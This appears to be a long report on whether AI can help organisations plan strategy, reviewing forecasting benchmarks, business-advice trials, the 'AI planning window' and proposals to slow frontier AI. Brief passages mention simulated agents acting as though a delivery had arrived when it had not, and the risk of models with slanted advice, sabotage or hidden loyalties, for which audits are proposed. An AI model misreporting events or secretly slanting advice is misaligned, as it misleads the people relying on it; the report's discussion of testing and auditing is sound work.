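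### How AI forecasters compare with experts

A team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, has competed against the best bots in six Metaculus tournaments. A negative score means the bots did worse than the team.

| Tournament | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
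| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 roughly corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability of 49 per cent when the professionals gave it 60. By summer 2026 the difference was far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual experts still had a slight edge, as four of the ten beat every bot. In the spring, the professionals had three days for each question and the bots had an hour and a half.

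Results are similar on ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasting. It uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so, as Epoch AI notes, a model can't have seen the answers in training. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points, and the institute expected AI to catch up around November 2026. By July it had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which found several systems statistically level with superforecasters.

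The superforecasters last made forecasts for that comparison in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on current questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes this weakness, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in the answer. The institute also acknowledges it and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

The other weakness is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for some questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 forecasters and found that none had demonstrably beaten the price it was given, so a model could score very well by copying that price. Ye and colleagues kept prices hidden, and all 12 of their models did worse than the market. The best model scored 0.546 and the market scored 0.498, where lower is better. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* reported beating the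 market, but on far fewer questions.

The Metaculus results are more convincing because people and bots answered the same questions in the same months. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. On ordinary short-range questions, the best AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters.

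Strategy depends on a harder kind of question, about what would happen if an organisation did one thing instead of another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander they expected AI to get better at them gradually, and thought it was still behind the best superforecasters.

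Like human forecasters, AI forecasters have trouble predicting AI progress. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published a proof of one in September.

### Simulations with delayed consequences

Early strategic decisions affect later ones, so a more realistic test would run long enough for early mistakes to do damage later. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in 2025, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In the original tests, even models that made good profits on average failed badly in some runs. A model might act as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, fail to sell anything and then spend the rest of the run on pointless complaints. Those models are long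 out of date, and the tests compared different models rather than different amounts of thinking.

FutureSim varies how much agents think over a long run, and it shows several ways they go wrong. GPT-5.5 assigned a probability of at least 50 per cent to about 27 per cent of its wrong final answers, which is a sign of overconfidence. Some agents treated conclusions in their old notes as established facts and made further mistakes as a result.

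Goel and colleagues also started five models from the forecasts of the weakest one and told them that their forecasts were scoring badly. After three simulated months of news, all five still scored worse than if they had made no forecasts, although some had done much better when they started from their own forecasts. This resembles Mintzberg's worry that a plan makes an organisation rigid, and it suggests that thinking longer may not help much if an agent starts from a bad plan.

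However, an agent's forecasts in FutureSim can't change the news, so the simulation tests only the agent's judgement. Business simulations let a model act, but people or other models have to invent how customers and rivals respond. If simulated customers are too easy to please, the model will learn the wrong lesson, as players do in a war game with bad rules.

The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on from the same point many times, which is impossible with history. They can then compare a model's forecast of the decision's effect with the actual effect in the game. Alexander describes this as a way to find out how much worse AI does on causal questions than on ordinary ones. If the researchers vary the model's effort setting, the test could also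 show whether more reasoning narrows the gap.

Tests that replay real events have a different weakness. A model may have learned the outcomes in training or may find them through a search engine. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims of superhuman forecasting that rest on such tests, because many of the researchers who ran them admit that information leaked. Goel and colleagues used only events after their models' training ended. They also built their own archive of dated articles because an ordinary search service didn't reliably filter by date. A test of a sixty-year strategy can't be limited to events after training, because the model could have read about any case old enough to have a known result.

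### AI advice on business strategy

Researchers can avoid that problem in business forecasts by asking about companies whose results aren't in yet. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, another study presented at the Strategy Science conference, Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde asked AI models, 346 experienced managers and three investors to predict which of 30 American technology ventures would raise more money in Kickstarter campaigns that were still under way. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was between 0.04 and 0.45 for the people and 0.74 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining people with AI did no better than that model alone.

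With only 30 ventures, a measured correlation of 0.74 means the true value could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.9. The best of several models was also probably somewhat lucky. Still, several models scored above 0.60, so the advantage over these managers was probably real. But a Kickstarter campaign ends within weeks, and products that look appealing tend to do well, so the result doesn't show that the models could predict which ventures would still be in business ten years later.

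AI may also be better at predicting some kinds of success than others. Riitta Katila and colleagues compared AI ratings of 981 start-ups in a Beijing competition with ratings by human experts. AI was better at predicting growth, measured by job advertisements, while the experts were better at predicting innovation, measured by patents. A board that relied only on AI ratings might therefore favour schemes that expand quickly over ones that try something new.

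It is easier to fake a good plan than a correct prediction. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each of ten business plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a European start-up programme. Investors were at least as interested in the AI versions as in the originals. GPT-3.5 was a weak model by current standards, so investor interest seems a poor measure of a good strategy. Language models write fluently, so they may do well on any test that relies on readers' opinions by being persuasive.

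In a trial in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly offered small-business owners an adviser based on GPT-4 and found no clear average effect on how their businesses performed. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial gained from the adviser, while those who had been struggling did worse. The struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems, which might explain the difference. Similarly, in the trial of business coaching in Tanzania, experienced owners gained and inexperienced ones lost. A newer model would probably give better advice, but owners would still have to recognise which advice to follow.

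A trial in the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's list of planned experiments, combines AI help with the theory-based approach that start-up founders learned in Italy and Britain. The plan was for at least 400 managers to spend about an hour on a real company acquisition in April and May 2026. All would get the same short training, and then some would use only web search, some ChatGPT, and some Aristotle, an AI system built at Bocconi University to guide them through a theory of the deal.

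The registry entry gives no results. The researchers planned to have experts rate the managers' theories, but before the trial began they changed a main measure to the accuracy of the managers' forecasts, which good writing is less likely to improve. They will judge accuracy by whether the acquisition meets seven goals within three years, so they can't report it before the end of 2028. All seven goals concern one deal, so if it goes well, managers who were simply optimistic will appear to have forecast well. The trial also runs ChatGPT at medium effort throughout, so it can't show whether a model that thought for longer would have given better advice.

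## Using a period of capable AI to plan

AI can improve a strategic decision only if its advice becomes good enough while the decision is still open. The AI planning window opens when AI advice starts to improve on what the decision makers would have chosen without it. It closes when they have made the choices the advice would inform, or when events have left them no choice.

The window for using AI to plan differs from one decision to another. It is probably already open for the water board's forecasts of next year's housebuilding, since the best AI systems now forecast short-range events about as well as the best people. It may not be open yet for the choice between the reservoir and the pipeline, because AI has done worse on questions about what an action would cause. The window can also close before the board votes. If the vote is in twelve months but the board first needs five months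 to negotiate with landowners, it needs advice about the site by month seven. If an AI system became good enough in month three, the board would have four months to use it instead of nine.

Most people who write about this period have larger choices in mind, such as how fast companies should develop AI and who should control it. These choices are part of macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale actions would most improve the long-run future.

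### Why the window might be short or long

The main reason to expect a short window is that AI now speeds up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August, experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI stressed that people still set the research priorities and judge the results. More experiments don't guarantee equally fast progress, but if the trend continues, governments may have only months to make decisions they would normally debate for years.

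The period could also be short because it starts late. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, from the macrostrategy research group Forethought, predicts that AI's strategic judgement will keep lagging behind skills that are easier to train. Forethought's launch announcement suggested that AI might do most AI research within two to eight years. If AI gets good at engineering well before it gets good at strategy, many of the important choices could be made before it can help with them.

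The window could be longer if companies slow down, as several people proposed in late 2026. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) suggests a law that would make a company wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.

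In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimates how much time this would gain. In the model Lifland uses, a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 delays the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait, if it continued throughout, would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

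OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

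Even a successful slowdown wouldn't necessarily lengthen the window. If good strategic advice depends on the same advances that force the choices, slowing them delays both the start and the end of the window. Amodei's waiting period could avoid this problem, because it would stop companies from using a new model to build its successor but needn't stop a government with access to the model from using it to plan.

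Outsiders also can't easily tell how soon the window will close. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. Planners therefore need strategies that still work if they misjudge the date by a year or more.

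### What people propose to do with it

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools. The first would make getting a forecast as easy as using a search engine. It would turn a vague question into several precise ones, look up how often similar events have happened, search for recent evidence and return a probability. The second would automate scenario planning. A user would describe a situation and a possible action, and AI models would play the main people and organisations while another model, as game master, decided the consequences of their choices. The tool would run the scenario hundreds of times and report where small changes altered the outcome. The third would analyse public records to suggest why a company or government acted as it did.

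Forethought thinks basic versions of all three are already feasible. It expects forecasting to improve most reliably, because forecasters soon find out whether they were right. By contrast, nobody can fully check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and a biased game master would distort every run.

Forethought's plan for automating macrostrategy is more ambitious. Forethought believes that getting AI capable of this research even three to six months earlier could matter enormously. It wants people to prepare by training managers to use the latest models, reserving computing power, and being ready to spend far more than $100 million running the models. It would also seek informal commitments from decision makers to consider the results. Thoughtful people would have to rate many arguments to train and test the models, because there are few examples of excellent macrostrategy and no answer key.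 Forethought estimates that useful training would need dozens of times more human ratings than an existing collection contains.

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, the engineer Eric Drexler expects rival countries to keep competing over AI for now. But he expects that as AI advances, none of them will be able to predict what weapons the others might develop or how a war with AI on both sides would end. That uncertainty could eventually make cooperation look safer than trying to win. Drexler therefore wants analysts to work out now how countries could quickly build defensive systems and verify each other's promises, so that leaders have a plan ready if they change their minds. Few leaders would have to support the plan today. Its weakness is that it assumes they will become willing to cooperate before a crisis leaves them no time.

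### Which questions can wait

Some AI strategy researchers think people should postpone many of the largest questions. They expect AI to multiply the world's capacity for strategic research a hundredfold, perhaps within several years. Work done today would then add little unless someone needs the answer sooner or the work helps bring about better AI research. On this view, researchers can leave their successors to decide how to divide distant galaxies, but they need to work out soon how to keep checks and balances functioning as AI takes over more government work.

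Others object that the extra research might never happen, or might come too late. A company might keep its best models to itself. AI might become excellent at engineering before it could do philosophy. People might also need years to accept an idea after someone had worked it out. If p is the chance that later research will make today's work only 1 per cent as valuable as it would otherwise be, today's work keeps an expected share of

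1 − 0.99p

of its value. This is about half if p is 50 per cent and about a ninth if p is 90 per cent. Some questions are many times more important than others, so a 50 per cent chance of better help later often wouldn't justify dropping a question. The two sides largely agree on this arithmetic. They disagree about how often p rises above 90 per cent.

Those who favour postponing questions reply that a simple discount may be misleading. Today's work on a question matters most if the extra help never comes, so researchers should ask how much influence they would have in that case, which could be more or less than average. They might also do more good by making the help arrive on time.

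Both sides can accept that preparations with long lead times should start early. A disease-monitoring network needs equipment and trained staff, and a political coalition needs people who trust each other. Better analysis in five years can't replace the work that should have been done in the meantime. The water board can leave 2060 water prices to a later board, but if it doesn't reserve the reservoir site soon, the landowner may sell it for housing.

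### What faster thinking can and cannot speed up

The stopping model shows what faster analysis might be worth. G is the most value that planning can add, τ is the time constant for gaining it, and c is the value lost per month of delay. If G is 100, c is 5 and AI cuts τ from 2 months to 0.2, the best planning time falls from about 4.6 months to 0.9, and the net gain rises from about 67 to 94.

In the model, having the tool adds about 27 points, and each month of waiting loses 5. A board that did nothing in the meantime should wait only if it expected the tool within about five and a half months. If each month of waiting lost 25 points, the limit would be about 2.6 months.

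These figures assume that the board can learn everything by thinking. Suppose instead that it can get only 60 of the 100 points this way. To get the other 40, it has to drill test holes and negotiate a trial supply of water with the neighbouring region. If the board does this for s months after it finishes thinking, the net gain from the trial is

40(1 − e^(−s/4)) − 5s.

The time constant is 4 months, because drilling and negotiation take as long as they take. With the best choice of time for each stage, the results are:

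| | Without AI (τ = 2) | With AI (τ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Months of thinking | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Months of trial | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Net gain from thinking | 32 | 55 |
| Net gain from trial | 6 | 6 |
| Total net gain | 38 | 61 |

Making the analysis ten times faster shortens the whole process only from 6.4 months to 3.6. After that, the board gains more from speeding up work outside the office. Another tenfold speedup in analysis would add only about 4 points, while halving the trial's time constant, perhaps by hiring a second drilling crew, would add 10.

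The numbers are invented, and thinking and acting won't always be so separate. AI might design a trial that needs fewer test holes, which would shorten the second stage too. It might also find an option that nobody had considered, which would raise G. But it can't find out how the neighbouring region behaves in a drought until one happens.

### From more thought to better results

Heavy use of AI planning is worthwhile only if extra thought produces better judgement. Tests on short-range forecasts suggest that it does, up to a point, but longer reasoning won't supply missing facts about water demand in 2070.

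AI can help planners by acting out a plan many times, as well as by reasoning about it for longer. In Green and Armstrong's experiments, students who acted out disputes predicted the endings about twice as well as people who only thought about them. Human planners can rarely act out a problem more than once or twice. If a plan has a flaw that shows up in 1 per cent of run-throughs, a team needs about 300 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, which AI players might complete in an afternoon.

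However, the successful players in those experiments were people. If versions of one model play the board, the neighbour and the landowners, they may share the same wrong idea of how landowners behave, and the error would recur in all 300 plays. Researchers could test this by having AI agents act out recent, obscure disputes and comparing their predictions with those of a single model that used the same amount of computation. Until they do, the case for AI-run games is promising but rests mostly on experiments with humans.

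Planners also need to be able to tell good advice from bad. They can check parts of a strategy, although no tool can check a whole one the way a computer checks a proof. They can verify its calculations, score its short-range predictions, and test the same method on past decisions using a model whose training data excludes the results. They could also ask forecasters to predict how a more capable and trusted AI would rate the plan in ten years, then score the forecasts once that AI has rated it. These checks would catch careless work, but they would be much less effective against a plan whose parts are all sound and whose main idea is wrong. The future AI also couldn't observe what would have happened under the plan that wasn't chosen.

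Decision makers then have to use the advice. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026) distinguishes what AI can do from how much discretion organisations give it, and argues that adoption will depend on verification and governance as well as ability. Strategy leaders surveyed by the consulting firm BCG said AI had consistently helped them only with market intelligence and research. Leaders may become more willing to use AI's advice as the tools improve, but they can still ignore analysis they already have, as officials did when they dismissed the Sigma games.

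Studies often arrive too late, and faster analysis would remove that obstacle. But a study that arrives on time can still fail for lack of funding or because no official wants it.

Automating planning could also remove some of its value. In reply to Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a reader with experience in scenario planning objected that much of the benefit comes from getting the right people into a room to think about the future. If they get four options from a computer, they may lose the skill of imagining others, and nobody will have used what they know about their own organisation. This objection is strongest against tools that produce finished reports. A board could instead play the drought game against AI opponents before every major vote. Its members would still get practice, and using AI would let them repeat the game often, which is what made the navy's interwar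 games unusual.

Finally, institutions have to act in time. British officials did not finish acting on most of the lessons from Exercise Cygnus, so a better list of lessons would probably have achieved little. Drexler replies that AI will speed up action as well as analysis by helping people design, build and deploy complex systems. This is plausible for software, contracts and draft laws. Voters, courts and rival governments will take longer to agree, and speeding them up isn't always desirable, since the public needs time to debate changes that affect everyone. AI therefore helps most when an institution already has the authority to act but lacks the staff to work out the details.

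### Risks of relying on AI strategists

A board that consults 1,000 copies of a model may feel that it has asked 1,000 advisers. Suppose each adviser's estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of ρ. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the correlation between copies' errors (ρ) is 0.6, averaging 1,000 copies reduces the typical error by only about 23 per cent. Averaging three different systems whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by about 32 per cent. Drexler argues that diverse systems with different biases can check each other even if none is trustworthy alone. Systems that really differ are hard to find, since most developers train their models on much of the same text.

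A plan can also be persuasive and wrong, and a board makes this more likely if it asks for revisions until it likes the plan. Forethought warns that people might trust such tools too much and recommends publishing information about where they perform badly. The board could have a different model argue against the plan, and test its reviewers by giving them old plans with known mistakes and counting how many they find.

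The advice may favour the company that made the model, which is most worrying for decisions about AI itself. For example, OpenAI wants developers to base shared limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Writing for Anthropic, Jared Kaplan (2026) calls the underlying measure an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits. One is that it does not depend on the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A government shouldn't rely on either company's model to settle this disagreement. A model's advice can be slanted even if nobody intends it, because developers make many choices in training that could affect its opinions. Forethought proposes independent organisations to test models' honesty and audit them for sabotage and hidden loyalties.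 Until such audits are reliable, a government should at least compare models from competing developers and keep some experts who have no stake in any of them.

Rivals will often have the same tools. If the neighbouring region uses the same model as the board, it may be able to predict the board's offer, and the two sides' gains in bargaining skill may cancel out. Forethought also worries that if results keep improving with more computation, the richest organisations will use their advantage to outmanoeuvre everyone else. AI is more useful when both sides can gain. For example, an AI mediator might find that the region would gladly sell water in wet years and keep it in dry ones, which could suit a board with its own reserves. The case for giving everyone access to strategic AI is therefore much stronger in negotiations than in contests.

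### Three ways to spend the same AI labour

Suppose an organisation has a fixed budget of AI labour for the whole period. It could use all of it to write one long plan, or many shorter plans that each have a trigger, an observable event that would put the plan into effect. Or it could use the labour to get ready to act, for example by preparing contracts, training staff and rehearsing.

A master plan makes most sense when the parts have to fit together and are hard to undo, as with a dam. The Tanzanian entrepreneurs who began with a theory made more coordinated changes and did better, and building projects with fully defined plans stayed closer to budget. But those entrepreneurs could change course within months. Jiang and colleagues found that planning far ahead with little data made decisions worse, and the AI agents that began with bad forecasts in FutureSim never fully recovered.

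When nobody knows which future will arrive, spreading the planning work over several is often better than concentrating on one. Suppose a plan that uses x units of AI labour is worth ln(1 + x) if its future arrives and nothing if it doesn't. With 100 units and ten possible futures, making a 10-unit plan for each future guarantees a value of about 2.4. A single 100-unit plan is worth about 4.6 if its future arrives, so it is better only if that future has more than about a 52 per cent chance. This example slightly overstates the advantage of the smaller plans, because a good 100-unit plan would be of some use in several futures.

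Short plans depend on good triggers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three figures that governments could use: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. A government might decide in advance that inspectors will visit within a week if the amount of research AI performs passes a certain level. It would need someone independent to check the figures, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its own figures.

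Even a trigger that no one has manipulated will sometimes be wrong. If danger is present 10 per cent of the time, and a trigger goes off in 80 per cent of dangerous cases and 10 per cent of safe ones, the chance of danger when it goes off is only 47 per cent. The first response should therefore take little effort and be easy to reverse, such as an inspection, with more demanding steps to follow if the inspectors find a problem.

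The strongest real-world evidence favours building the capacity to act. South Korea had testing capacity ready for Covid-19, while the United Kingdom had unfinished lists, and New Orleans had unfinished transport plans when Katrina struck. These cases are few, and South Korea's experience of MERS may explain much of its success. The extended model also favours building capacity, since speeding up the trial is worth more than speeding up analysis that is already fast.

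An organisation can also build the wrong kind of capacity, such as the English system that could trace only small numbers of contacts. It therefore has to plan enough first to find out which abilities would be useful in several futures. AI labour can't build a laboratory by itself or keep one funded after a decade without a crisis. It could do much of the paperwork that British officials left undone after Cygnus, if someone with authority asked for it and signed the result.

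The water board would probably need only a few weeks of AI-assisted analysis to choose which options to keep open. It could then write short plans for a run of dry winters, a sudden rise in housebuilding and the neighbouring region refusing to sell water. Most of the remaining AI labour could go into reserving the site, drafting the supply contract and finding leaks. The board should commission a detailed master plan for the reservoir only when construction is close.
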